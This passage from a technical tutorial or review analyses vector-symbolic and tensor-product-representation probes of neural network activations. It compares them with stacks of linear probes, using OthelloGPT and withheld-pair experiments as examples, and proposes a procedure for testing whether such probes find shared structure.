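For example, suppose there is one filler, the roles are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the regression probe's scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$. Unbinding with the role vectors gives $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + 2s_2$, while unbinding with $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $s_1$ and $s_2$. Zhang and McCoy's regularized inverse, with $\lambda = 0.1$, would leave a little crosstalk, making the first score $0.84s_1 + 0.08s_2$.

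The least-squares equivalence does not apply to their probes, because their model predicts activations from role-filler pairs and they then invert it. These probes still largely match the accuracy of ordinary trained probes on both digit sequences and sentences.

### Weight decay as a prior across roles and fillers

An analyst can also skip the target hypervector and train the final scores with a softmax and cross-entropy. The loss then depends on the encoder only through $W = GA$. Many encoders can give the same $W$, and weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squares of $A$'s entries to the loss, favours the smallest of them. If the codes are linearly independent, this is $A = G^\top(GG^\top)^{-1}W$, with squared norm

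$$\|A\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(W^\top (GG^\top)^{-1} W\big).$$

Training the encoder with weight decay therefore has the same optimum as training $W$ directly with this penalty. The formula and its consequences below are calculations from a standard least-norm argument, not experimental findings.

If the codes are exactly orthogonal and consist of +1s and −1s, $GG^\top$ is $D$ times the identity, and the penalty is $\|W\|^2/D$. At $D$ = 4,096, this is 4,096 times weaker than the penalty on separate ridge-penalized probes. If the probe divides its scores by $D$, the penalty is 4,096 times stronger than on separate probes. Using the same weight-decay setting for both kinds of probe can therefore produce a difference that is not due to binding. Tuning the setting separately for each, or giving the codes unit length, avoids this problem.

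Random codes come close to this penalty only if $D$ is much larger than $mK$. Small cosines between codes are not enough, because thousands of them can add up. For orthogonal codes, all eigenvalues of $GG^\top/D$ are 1. For random codes, a standard approximation from random matrix theory puts them between $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, where $\gamma = mK/D$. At $D$ = 4,096, this range is 0.61 to 1.48 for the 192 Othello pairs, so the penalty is nearly that of separate probes. For the 3,000 pairs in the sentence example, the range is 0.02 to 3.4, so weight decay penalizes some combinations of pairs more than 100 times as heavily as others, and the random draw determines which ones.

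Codes can also have similarities that the analyst chose. Consider two pairs whose codes have length 1 and cosine $\rho$, with probe directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. The penalty is

$$\frac{\|w_1 + w_2\|^2}{2(1+\rho)} + \frac{\|w_1 - w_2\|^2}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the penalty on the difference between the directions is nine times as large as the penalty on their sum. Training will thus keep the two directions similar unless separating them improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on $W$ in which the cosine between two codes is the correlation between the corresponding weights.

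For a TPR, $GG^\top = RR^\top \otimes FF^\top$, so the prior correlation between two pairs is the cosine between their role vectors times the cosine between their filler vectors. An analyst who reads digits from a language model could give 4 and 5 more similar vectors than 4 and 9. This would improve accuracy if the model represents nearby digits in similar directions, but would otherwise reduce it, especially when there is little training data.

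Multi-task regression uses the same kind of penalty. It fits several related outputs together, with a matrix that specifies how similar their weights should be. In a VSA probe, each role-filler pair is a task and $GG^\top$ is that matrix. Adding the trace penalty to an ordinary stack of linear probes gives the same prior without hypervectors.

If the encoder instead learns to reproduce hypervectors, deliberate similarities between the codes leave $\hat W$ unchanged and only mix its scores afterwards. Suppose the subject and object roles have cosine 0.8 and the regression probe reads "The dog chased the cat" perfectly. For the subject role, *dog* scores 1, but *cat* scores 0.8 because it is the object. The similarity has cut the margin from 1 to 0.2 without helping the probe learn anything. Exact unbinding would restore the margin.

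Research on output codes describes a related trade-off between making codes easy to predict from the input and making them easy to tell apart. *Maximum Margin Output Coding* (2012) points out that random projections do not specifically promote either property. Making codes similar where the activations are similar makes them easier to predict but harder to tell apart.

### Bundles passed through a sign

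Many VSAs apply the sign function to a bundle so that its entries are again +1 or −1. This changes the target, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the theorem that every function of variables with values +1 and −1 is a unique sum of products of those variables. For the sign of three pair codes $a$, $b$ and $c$, the expansion is

$$\operatorname{sign}(a+b+c) = \frac{a+b+c-abc}{2},$$

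with all products element by element. One can check it by trying the cases: three +1s give $(3-1)/2 = 1$, and two +1s and a −1 give $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Reversing all signs reverses the result.

The target now contains half of each pair code and a new term, $-abc/2$, where $abc$ is the code of the whole triple. Since regression is linear in its targets, we can fit the parts separately and add the results. The three pair codes contribute half of the old encoder, and halving all scores does not change their order. The triple code is nearly orthogonal to every pair code, so for a clean bundle it adds only about as much crosstalk as a fourth pair would.

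The effect on the encoder's cosine with the target is larger. The four terms have equal length and are nearly orthogonal, so the triple accounts for a quarter of the target's squared length. A linear encoder that identifies all three pairs perfectly but has no information about their combination therefore has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87$. This maximum falls towards $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ as the number of pairs grows.

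With an even number of pairs, some sums are zero and need a rule. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) allows any rule for ties and states that all terms of even order vanish. That is true for an odd number of inputs but not for two. If ties become −1, as seems to be the case for Bronzini and colleagues, the expansion is

$$\operatorname{sign}(a+b) = \frac{-1+a+b+ab}{2}.$$

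The constant accounts for the null model's cosine of 0.5. The last term, $ab$, is the product of all four words in the analogy, such as *Denmark*, *krone*, *Mexico* and *peso*.

The sign function put the four-word code $ab$ into every training target. For OLMo-2, the probe retrieved the target together with all the other words of the analogy in 4.4% of cases, the highest share of the six models. Bronzini and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer internal representation. But if the key in these cases was the product of the three other words, $ab$ would give *peso* even if the language model represented only the two pairs.

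The same calculation matters when comparing a linear encoder with the original nonlinear one. Two pairs also give a cosine ceiling of 0.87 for a linear encoder that has no information about the combination. An encoder that ends in a tanh can exceed this ceiling without any more information, because $-1+a+b$ only takes the values 1, −1 and −3, and a steep tanh turns these into the exact target. The original encoder's reported cosine of 0.89 for Llama 3.1 is slightly above the linear ceiling. An analyst should therefore compare the two encoders by how often they retrieve the right concept, or train the linear one on the plain sum.

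### Other losses, hidden layers and early stopping

The formula $A = G^\top \hat W$ depends on squared error. Under a different loss, the choice of targets can affect accuracy, as it did in Rifkin's experiments on abalone, a dataset with 29 classes. Support vector machines, whose solutions are not linear in their targets, had an error rate of 79.7% with one-vs-all classifiers and 73.2% with random codes of length 49. With regularized least squares, the rates were 72.7% and 72.8%. The codes therefore gave no advantage under squared error, and switching to that loss improved the one-vs-all classifiers about as much as the codes had improved the support vector machines.

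Poor tuning can produce a much larger apparent advantage. Allwein and colleagues found error rates of 40.9% for one-vs-all support vector machines and 14.3% for random codes on satellite images with six classes. When Rifkin tuned the classifiers by cross-validation, the rates were 7.80% and 7.65%. *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* (Rifkin and Klautau, 2004) concludes that one-vs-all is as accurate as any other scheme if the underlying classifiers are well tuned. The linear baseline for a VSA probe therefore needs as much tuning effort as the probe itself.

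Bronzini and colleagues train with a loss of binary cross-entropy on each element plus 0.1 times the squared error. In practice, this is far from least squares. Squared error alone would make a constant output settle at the average target, about −0.5, but their null model's outputs averaged −0.88.

If the probe's hidden layers are trained along with its last layer, the codes also influence which features the network learns. The probe may then differ from a direct classifier with the same hidden layers, even under squared error. If the hidden layers are frozen, the last layer is a linear encoder on fixed features, and everything above applies to it.

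A linear encoder trained on hypervector targets can correspond exactly to the ordinary stack even if training stops early. If the encoder starts at zero and learns by plain gradient descent on the squared error, every update to $A$ is $G^\top$ times the update that the ordinary stack would receive. So $A = G^\top \hat W$ holds at every step, where $\hat W$ is the partly trained stack. A random starting point breaks the exact correspondence, as does an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately.

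With a classification loss, early stopping matters because the trace penalty describes only the final optimum. Each gradient step on $A$ changes $W$ by $GG^\top$ times the ordinary gradient step. Training is therefore fastest along the combinations of pairs with the largest eigenvalues of $GG^\top$, which weight decay also penalizes least. Stopping training early can therefore bias a probe toward similar directions for pairs with similar codes, even without weight decay.

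## How to test for shared structure and read the learned role vectors

A bottleneck or a prior can make the linear probes for different pairs share structure, but this helps only if the activations have that structure. Lee and colleagues looked for shared structure in OthelloGPT in May 2026. Their compressed TPR probe is about as accurate as the full stack of linear probes, and its role vectors form a pattern that resembles the board. However, the accuracy is weaker evidence of shared structure than the published comparison suggests, and the pattern depends partly on the choice of basis, since different bases can give the same scores.

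### Earlier probes of OthelloGPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT and were the first to probe it for the state of the board. They labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes had error rates above 20%, compared with 27% to 29% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes, one for each square, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT had no simple linear representation of the board.

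Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from whether a disc was black or white to whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. To see why the labels matter, let $x$ be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $x$ and $t$ have the same sign, and a linear probe cannot compute this even if the activation contains both numbers.

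A VSA probe with a linear encoder and fixed role vectors would have failed on the same labels. On this network, choosing the right fillers mattered far more than choosing between a TPR probe and a stack of linear probes.

### The bilinear and trilinear probes

The TPR probe with scores $r_s^\top B f_c$ is bilinear, meaning that its scores are linear in the role vector and in the filler vector separately. The trilinear version, which has separate vectors for rows and columns, turns the activation into a three-dimensional array $T$, and the score of content $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

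$$\sum_{a,b,e} T_{abe}\, u_{ia}\, v_{jb}\, f_{ce},$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of the row and $v_j$ the vector of the column. The role vector of a square is therefore the outer product $u_i \otimes v_j$, and 16 learned vectors describe all 64 squares.

Lee and colleagues trained the linear and TPR probes with cross-entropy for one pass through 295,699 examples. On layer 7 of 8, linear, bilinear and trilinear probes all reached 99% accuracy.

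The TPR probes need at least two filler dimensions to do this, and they would with any network. Lee and colleagues instead take this requirement as a sign that the role vectors alone do not produce the accuracy. With one filler dimension, each $f_c$ is a single number, and the three scores for a square are these numbers multiplied by the same factor. If the factor is positive, the probe picks the content with the largest $f_c$, and if it is negative, the one with the smallest. It can never pick the content with the middle value, whatever the activation contains.

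### Full-dimensional probes

A full-dimensional TPR probe, with 64 role dimensions or with 8 for rows and 8 for columns, only reparameterizes the linear probes. In the trilinear probe, for example, if $u_i$ has a single 1 at position $i$ and $v_j$ a single 1 at position $j$, then $u_i \otimes v_j$ selects one slice of $T$ that no other square uses. The slice contains two numbers, each a separate linear function of the activation, which is all a three-way softmax needs.

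Lee and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying out the effective linear probes and comparing them with independently trained linear probes. Before taking cosines, they subtracted each square's average direction, which doesn't affect the softmax. The full-dimensional TPR probe matched the linear probes almost perfectly for every pair of square and content.

The row vectors of the full-dimensional trilinear probe were also nearly orthogonal, and their matrix had singular values near 1. These vectors therefore do not show which rows are adjacent on the board. The probe could have produced the same scores with any eight linearly independent row vectors.

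### What the compressed probe saves

Compression starts below 64 role dimensions. At $d_r = 56$, the effective probes still have high cosine similarity to the independently trained ones. The probe with 56,582 parameters, which has $d_r = 52$ and $d_f = 2$, still reaches 99%.

But because of the softmax, the linear stack's 98,304 parameters include one redundant direction per square. Without this redundancy, the stack has $64 \times 2 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ parameters, and the TPR probe has about 14% fewer instead of 42% fewer. The trilinear probe with dimensions 8, 8 and 2 has 65,670 parameters, slightly more than the linear stack without the redundancy.

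The compressed TPR probe has redundant parameters too. The encoder can cancel any change of basis for the role vectors, which makes $52^2 = 2{,}704$ parameters redundant. The six numbers in the filler vectors are also redundant, because a linear map and a shift can take any three points in a plane that do not lie on a line to any other three such points. The encoder can cancel the linear map, and the shift does not change the softmax output. This leaves 53,872 free parameters, 18% fewer than the linear stack.

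The table compares the probes in both ways. The free-parameter counts are calculated from the probe sizes, not taken from the paper.

| Probe | Parameters as built | Free parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear stack | 98,304 | 65,536 | 99% |
| Trilinear TPR, 8 × 8 × 2 | 65,670 | 65,536 | 99% |
| Bilinear TPR, 52 × 2 | 56,582 | 53,872 | 99% |
| Linear stack truncated to rank 80 | 56,320 | 44,800 | 85% |
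| Linear stack truncated to rank 120 | 84,480 | 62,400 | 99% |

Putting each square's two differences in one row of 2 × 512 = 1,024 weights gives a matrix with 64 rows. The bottleneck limits the rank of this matrix to 52, and the bilinear probe with $d_r = 52$ and $d_f = 2$ can express every 64 × 1,024 matrix within that limit. Matrices of rank 52 have $52 \times (64 + 1{,}024 - 52) = 53{,}872$ free parameters, which matches the earlier count.

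A rank of 52 means there are 12 independent linear relations among the squares. Each relation gives every square a weight, such that the weighted sum of the squares' directions is zero. The same weights have to work for both differences, for example "empty or occupied" and "mine or the opponent's". The compressed probe shares structure between squares only in this sense.

The four centre squares can make the saving look larger than it is. They are never empty in Othello, so each needs only one direction to separate the two kinds of disc. A linear stack that accounts for this has 124 directions and 63,488 parameters, and the compressed TPR probe as built is only 11% smaller than that.

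### Comparing it with a low-rank probe

Lee and colleagues checked whether the trained linear stack simply has low rank by truncating its SVD. At rank 80, the stack has about as many parameters as the TPR probe as built, but reaches only 85%. It reaches 99% at rank 120, with about 50% more parameters than the TPR probe. They conclude that the TPR probe has learned a structural decomposition beyond a low-rank one.

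This comparison changes when we count free parameters. The stack of rank 80 has 17% fewer than the TPR probe, so the two are not the same size, and the stack of rank 120 has 16% more, not 50% more. A stack of rank 100 has 54,000, close to the TPR probe's total.

Lee and colleagues don't report a directly trained low-rank probe, which would be a fairer baseline than a truncated one. However, their result shows that a much better low-rank probe exists. The TPR probe's scores pass through a matrix $B$ with 104 entries, so its effective linear probes form a stack of rank at most 104. This stack makes the same predictions as the TPR probe, so it also has 99% accuracy, without the rank of 120 that truncation needs.

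A plain low-rank probe of rank 104 can express every function that the TPR probe can, and it has 55,744 free parameters, only 3.5% more than the TPR probe. The product structure therefore saves at most that difference at this width. Training might still find a good solution more easily in one form than in the other, but testing this requires an experiment with both.

Shrinking the role vectors further would not change this much. A low-rank stack of width $2d_r$ has $2d_r(640 - 2d_r)$ free parameters, and the TPR probe has $d_r(1{,}088 - d_r)$. The stack never has more than 1.18 times as many parameters as the TPR probe, however small $d_r$ becomes. Both probes need an encoder from 512 numbers to $2d_r$, which accounts for most of their parameters. The product structure only reduces the number of parameters needed for the pair codes, and Othello has few pairs.

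In the sentence example with three roles and 1,000 fillers, a low-rank stack of width 100 has 351,200 parameters as built. A TPR probe of the same width, with $d_r = 2$ and $d_f = 50$, has 101,206. If both were equally accurate, that would be much better evidence for shared structure than any result from the Othello board, because it would mean that the 1,000 fillers need only 50 dimensions and that the same 50 work for every role.

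Compression can have other causes. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* studies linear maps that decode facts from a language model, one for each relation. A simple network of three-way arrays, a form related to the TPR probe, can compress a collection of these maps without much loss of accuracy. The paper also applies each map to the subjects of every other relation and finds that the maps extract recurring, coarse-grained information rather than encoding distinct relations, which explains why they are so redundant. A similar test on Othello is to check how well the probe for one square predicts the contents of its neighbours. If it predicts them well, the probes may share directions because neighbouring squares tend to have similar contents, rather than because the network separates squares from contents.

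### Analogies do not test for sharing

Arithmetic on activations may seem to be a more direct test of role-filler structure. Zhang and McCoy worked with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. They found that the activations satisfy analogies such as

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle \approx \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle.$$

The right sequence was the closest match in 99.2% of cases. These analogies follow from a tensor product representation (TPR), in which changing the second number from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector.

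The derivation is correct, but the analogies would also hold without any shared structure. Suppose every pair of position and number has its own unrelated vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for its pairs. The vectors for 3 in the first position, 1 in the second and 0 in the third then cancel, and the sum on the left equals the activation for $\langle 2\,5\,7\rangle$. The analogy shows that the contributions of different positions add up, which is also what makes linear probes work, but it does not compare the same number in two different positions.

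### What the role vectors show

In the study by Lee and colleagues, the clearest sign of structure is the arrangement of the role vectors. In a three-dimensional picture of the 64 role vectors at $d_r = 52$, the squares lie on a saddle-shaped surface with the rows and columns of the board in order, even though the probe received no information about which squares are adjacent.

To measure this, Lee and colleagues took each square with $k$ neighbours on the board, counting diagonals, and found the $k$ squares whose role vectors were closest to its own. About 60% of these were true neighbours, whereas random choice would give about 11%. Most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

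They also computed the cosine between the role vectors for each of the 2,016 pairs of squares, and grouped the pairs by how many rows and columns apart the squares are. Predicting each cosine with its group's average explains 54% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.54$).

Two controls show how much of this the probe or the data could produce without OthelloGPT:

- **Random coding** keeps the boards from real games but replaces each activation. Every pair of square and content gets a random vector of 512 numbers, and the sum of the 64 vectors for a board takes the place of the activation. The resulting $R^2$ is 0.24.
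- **Random boards** have contents chosen independently for each square. Most of these boards cannot arise from a list of moves, so the activations presumably have to be synthetic here too. The resulting $R^2$ is 0.03.

Both control probes reach 99% accuracy on their own data. The pairs fall into 63 groups, and fitting one average per group to 2,016 unrelated numbers would give an $R^2$ of about 0.03 by chance. The TPR form therefore creates no board pattern by itself. Boards from real games create one because nearby squares have related contents, and OthelloGPT's activations add considerably more.

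The filler vectors are less informative. The three vectors form a triangle whose main axis separates empty from occupied squares and whose other axis separates the two players' discs. The shape of this triangle cannot be evidence about the network, because the encoder and the softmax can turn any triangle of filler vectors into any other.

### Why the cosines are not determined

The role vectors have the same problem to a lesser extent. Let $P$ be any invertible matrix with $d_r$ rows and columns. If we replace every role vector $r_s$ with $P^\top r_s$ and have the encoder produce $P^{-1}B$ instead of $B$, the scores do not change:

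$$(P^\top r_s)^\top P^{-1} B f_c = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

The cosines between role vectors do change. Take two squares with role vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and one filler, so that $B$ is a column. If the encoder produces $B = (3,6)$, the scores are 3 and 6. Now let

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The role vectors become $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the encoder produces $(0,3)$, and the scores are still 3 and 6. The cosine between the role vectors rises from 0 to 0.8. If the off-diagonal 1s were −1s, it would be −0.8. All three probes make the same predictions for every activation.

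Lee and colleagues mention in their appendix that TPR factorizations are not unique. If we arrange the effective linear probes in a 64 × 3 × 512 array, the TPR probe is a Tucker decomposition of that array, which is a smaller core array multiplied by a matrix along each axis. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025) explain in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* that any invertible change to one of these matrices can be undone in the core, so recovering unique factors requires extra constraints. They prove that the factors are unique, up to the order and scale of the components, if the matrices have no negative entries and are sparse enough, and the core meets some conditions. An analyst who wants to interpret individual coordinates of the role vectors could train a probe with such constraints.

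Element-wise binding removes most of this freedom. A MAP probe with learned codebooks has the form of a canonical polyadic decomposition, which Saha and colleagues describe as unique under mild conditions, except for the order and scale of its components. Rescaling can still change the cosines between role vectors without changing the scores, for example if we double the first entry of every role vector and the encoder halves the first entry of the hypervector.

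Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found this scaling problem in recommender systems, where a model multiplies learned vectors for users and items. In one of their examples, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero without changing the model's predictions.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, not the cosine, and proves that the ambiguity in scale disappears if the vectors must have length 1 during training. This constraint would not be enough for a TPR probe. The cosines depend on the symmetric matrix $PP^\top$, which has 1,378 free entries when $d_r = 52$, and requiring 64 role vectors to have length 1 imposes only 64 conditions on it.

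Steck and colleagues show that penalizing each factor separately makes the solution unique up to rotation, which does not affect cosines, while penalizing the product of the factors does not make it unique in this way. The same reasoning applies to a TPR probe with weight decay on the role vectors, the filler vectors and the encoder, because only one choice of $PP^\top$ minimizes the total penalty. Lee and colleagues used weight decay, but probably not for long enough to determine the cosines. With their learning rate and decay both at 0.01, the usual form of weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, or about 20% over the roughly 2,300 steps in one pass through the data. The starting values and the optimizer therefore probably influenced the role vectors too.

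Even a unique solution may not be the meaningful one. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the solution that weight decay selects gives the best measure of similarity.

### Quantities that do not depend on the basis

Steck and colleagues suggest comparing vectors in the original space instead of the learned one. For a TPR probe, this means comparing the effective linear probes, which are the same for every $P$. An analyst can take the direction that separates a player's own discs from the opponent's at each square, compute the cosines between these directions, and repeat the neighbour test on the cosines. The same calculation works for linear probes trained separately, so the analyst can also check whether the TPR probe was necessary to find the pattern.

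There is some reason to think it was not. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, in The Gradient, describes the vectors learned by 64 separately trained nonlinear probes, one for each square. Plotted in three dimensions, they form a grid like "draped cloth on a ball", with adjacent squares next to each other. Probes trained on a network with random weights do not produce this shape. The 64 probes shared no parameters, so the board pattern must have come from the activations and the data.

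The role vectors also determine a projection that does not depend on the basis. If $R$ is the matrix with the role vectors as rows, the projection $RR^+$ is the same for $R$ and $RP$, and it has an entry for every pair of squares. It equals the identity matrix minus the projection onto the 12 relations, so only those relations can produce nonzero entries off the diagonal. A relation that gives two neighbouring squares opposite signs increases the entry for that pair. An analyst can run both geometry tests on $RR^+$ instead of on cosines. For a full-dimensional probe, $RR^+$ is the identity matrix, so the scores determine nothing about how the role vectors are arranged.

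### What the controls leave open

The controls answer part of the objection about the basis. The three probes have the same form, so if their training procedure produced a basis that made neighbouring squares look similar, all three should show the pattern equally. They do not, so OthelloGPT's activations must have contributed to it. The size of the effect is less certain, because the $R^2$ of 0.54 comes from one basis, and another basis with the same scores could give a different number. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the number varies in practice, but Lee and colleagues report no such repeats.

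Unlike OthelloGPT's activations, the random codes are nearly orthogonal to one another and contain only the board. The activations also contain information about moves, and which moves are legal depends on lines of adjacent squares. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can read which discs the latest move flipped. A third control could use random codes with the same pairwise cosines as the directions in OthelloGPT. If this control also gave an $R^2$ near 0.54, the similarity of those directions would be enough to explain the pattern.

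The board-like pattern could also come from the network's move embeddings. Nanda and colleagues compared each square's "empty" direction with the vector that first-layer attention heads write when a player moves there. The average cosine over 60 squares was −0.86, so "empty" is close to the opposite of "someone has played here". The vector for a move is a linear function of that move's learned embedding, so if adjacent squares have similar embeddings, their "empty" directions would be similar too. A TPR probe could then show a board-like pattern even if the network stores only 60 separate facts about which moves have occurred. An analyst can check this by running the neighbour test on the embeddings.

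### What interventions can distinguish

Probing accuracy shows only correlation, so Lee and colleagues also edited the activations. They chose an occupied square, changed its disc to the other player's or removed it, and worked out which moves would be legal on the new board. They then added a vector to the activation at every layer after the last move. The error is the number of illegal moves that OthelloGPT predicts plus the number of legal moves it misses.

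Earlier studies used the same test. For changing the colour of a disc, the average was 2.72 errors without an intervention. Li and colleagues' gradient-based method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 by adding a linear probe direction. For removing a disc, adding the "empty" direction reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

With the TPR probe, the intervention starts from a change in the matrix $B$,

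$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top,$$

and the pseudoinverse of the encoder turns this into a change in the activation. Linear, bilinear and trilinear probes all bring the error close to zero, even for several squares at once. Lee and colleagues conclude that the TPR probe captures causal mechanisms for predicting the next move.

The interventions show that the directions matter to the network, but not that the factorization does. The pseudoinverse always returns a weighted sum of the effective linear probes, so every TPR intervention is also an intervention with linear probe directions. Since both methods are already near zero, the test has little room to show a difference between them. The search over intervention strengths leaves even less room, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths per edited square, separately for each test case. With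 three edited squares, this gives 1,000 attempts per case.

The TPR intervention also depends on the basis, so it can differ between two probes that make identical predictions. In the earlier example with role vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an intervention on square 1 adds $(1,0)$ to $B$, which raises the score of square 1 by 1 and leaves square 2 unchanged. In the equivalent probe with role vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the intervention adds $(2,1)$, which raises the score of square 1 by 5 and that of square 2 by 4.

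Replacing $r_s$ in $\Delta B$ with column $s$ of $R^+$ removes this dependence. For the role vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the column for square 1 is $(2,-1)/3$, and the scores again change by 1 and 0. With 64 squares in 52 dimensions, no intervention can always leave all the other scores unchanged, but this one minimizes the total squared disturbance.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or uses separate subspaces for squares and contents, and they leave the question of how their findings relate to the network's mechanisms for future work. The interventions do not support a stronger claim.

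### A procedure

The following steps test whether a VSA or TPR probe has found shared structure. The formulas in step 4 are for the Othello board, with three fillers and $d_f = 2$.

1. Multiply out the effective linear probes and subtract each role's average direction, if the probe uses a softmax.
2. Compare them with linear probes trained separately on the same data. Two stacks of linear probes trained from different seeds show how high the cosines can be expected to get.
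3. Shrink the role and filler vectors below their full-dimensional sizes and record the accuracy at each size. The accuracy of a full-dimensional probe is not evidence of sharing.
4. At each size, train a low-rank stack directly, with as much tuning as the TPR probe, and match the free parameters. A TPR probe with $d_r(1{,}088 - d_r)$ free parameters corresponds to a stack of the rank $k$ for which $k(640 - k)$ is closest to that number.
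5. Test for geometry in the effective probes or in $RR^+$, and run the same test on the separately trained linear probes. If raw cosines between role vectors are reported as well, the weight decay and the starting values should be reported with them.
6. Repeat the geometry test with random codes in place of the activations, and again with random combinations of fillers. A network with random weights is a useful addition.
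7. Repeat everything with several seeds. If the cosines between role vectors vary while the effective probes stay the same, the variation comes from the basis.

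## How to test a probe on fillers and combinations it was not trained on

If the probes for different roles share structure, training a probe on one role should help it read another. An analyst can test this by leaving a pair, a filler or a role out of the probe's training data. Leaving out a pair could mean that *dog* never occurs as the object, although it occurs as the subject and other words occur as the object. Leaving out a filler would mean that *dog* never occurs at all, and leaving out a role would mean that no label identifies the object. The network itself may have been trained on all of these many times, so the test shows how its activations are organized, not how well it handles new combinations.

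### Withheld pairs

Least squares cannot learn a withheld pair, with or without a VSA. If (object, *dog*) never occurs in training, its target is always 0, so the regression sets its weights to zero. An encoder trained on bundles of random codes mixes the same regression scores, so its score for the pair is only crosstalk. Ordinary regression probes with an unpenalized constant will never choose *dog* as the object. Their scores for a role always add up to 1, because the targets do, so at least one other word has a positive score. If a VSA probe's role vectors are similar, it also gives *dog* a false object score whenever *dog* is the subject.

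A factorized probe, such as the TPR probe of Lee and colleagues, learns one vector per filler and uses it in every role. The direction for filler $k$ in role $j$ is

$$w_{jk} = V_j f_k,$$

where $V_j$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $d_f$ columns that combines the encoder with the role vector. Suppose that training has produced these directions, and that filler $c$ never occurred in role 2:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
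|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Role 2 | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | ? |

With one filler dimension, each filler vector is a single number. If $V_1 = (1,0)$, role 1 gives $f_a = 1$, $f_b = -1$ and $f_c = 2$. The two known directions in role 2 then give $V_2 = (0,3)$, so the probe predicts $2 \times (0,3) = (0,6)$ for $c$ in role 2.

Suppose instead that training a probe on all the data gives the direction $(1,1)$. No multiple of $(0,3)$ equals $(1,1)$, so the hypothesis of one shared filler dimension is false. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, but this is weak evidence of partial success because cosines this large are common in two dimensions.

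Two filler dimensions can accommodate $(1,1)$, for example with $f_a = (1,0)$, $f_b = (-1,0)$ and $f_c = (0,1)$. But then $a$ and $b$ determine only the first column of $V_2$. The direction for $c$ is the second column, which could be anything, so the probe can now fit the withheld pair but can no longer predict it.

Determining $V_2$ generally takes $d_f$ fillers in role 2 whose vectors are linearly independent, or $d_f + 1$ suitable fillers if the probe uses a softmax, because a softmax determines only the differences between directions. The training data must also include $c$ in other roles often enough to determine $f_c$. If role 1 alone determines $f_c$, the prediction is $V_2 V_1^+ w_{1c}$.

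The Othello probe with $d_f = 2$ has only three fillers, so withholding one of them for a square leaves too few to predict it from that square's other fillers. The role vectors still allow a prediction, because the probe's 12 linear relations among the squares use the same weights for both differences between contents. If a square's "mine or the opponent's" direction is a weighted sum of those directions at other squares, the same weighted sum of their "empty" directions predicts its "empty" direction.

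This test can distinguish a TPR probe from a plain low-rank stack, whereas accuracy on pairs seen in training hardly can. The rank-104 stack that matches the Othello TPR probe has a separate row of $G$ for each pair. No training example affects the row of a withheld pair, so weight decay shrinks it to zero. Low rank alone therefore provides no information about the pair, and any success of the TPR probe on it must come from the product structure.

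If the analyst trains the final scores directly, a bottleneck with fixed random codes does produce a prediction, but the prediction is arbitrary. In the earlier example with $D = 2$, filler $b$ in role 2 had the same code as filler $a$ in role 1, so the probe would predict the same direction for both, whatever the network does.

### What withheld-pair experiments have found

Zhang and McCoy ran this test on tensor product encoders (TPEs), which predict activations from role-filler pairs. Their small recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, each between 1 and 20. For every position they withheld one number, such as 2 in the first position and 7 in the second, and tested the TPE on 5,000 sequences that each contained at least one withheld pair of number and position. The accuracy below is the share of sequences that the network's decoder still output correctly when given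 the TPE's prediction instead of the true activation.

| Task | Network | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, withheld pairs | $R^2$, familiar pairs | $R^2$, withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Simple RNN | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Copy | LSTM | 100% | 96.3% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy | GRU | 99.9% | 82.3% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Reverse | Simple RNN | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Reverse | LSTM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
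| Reverse | GRU | 100% | 91.0% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. Zhang and McCoy write that these networks stay above 90% on withheld pairs, except for the GRU that copies.

These results have no baseline for comparison, which makes them hard to interpret. If the six positions contribute equally to the variance, a model that predicts five positions perfectly and has no information about withheld pairs would already reach an $R^2$ of about 0.8, not far below the reported 0.90.

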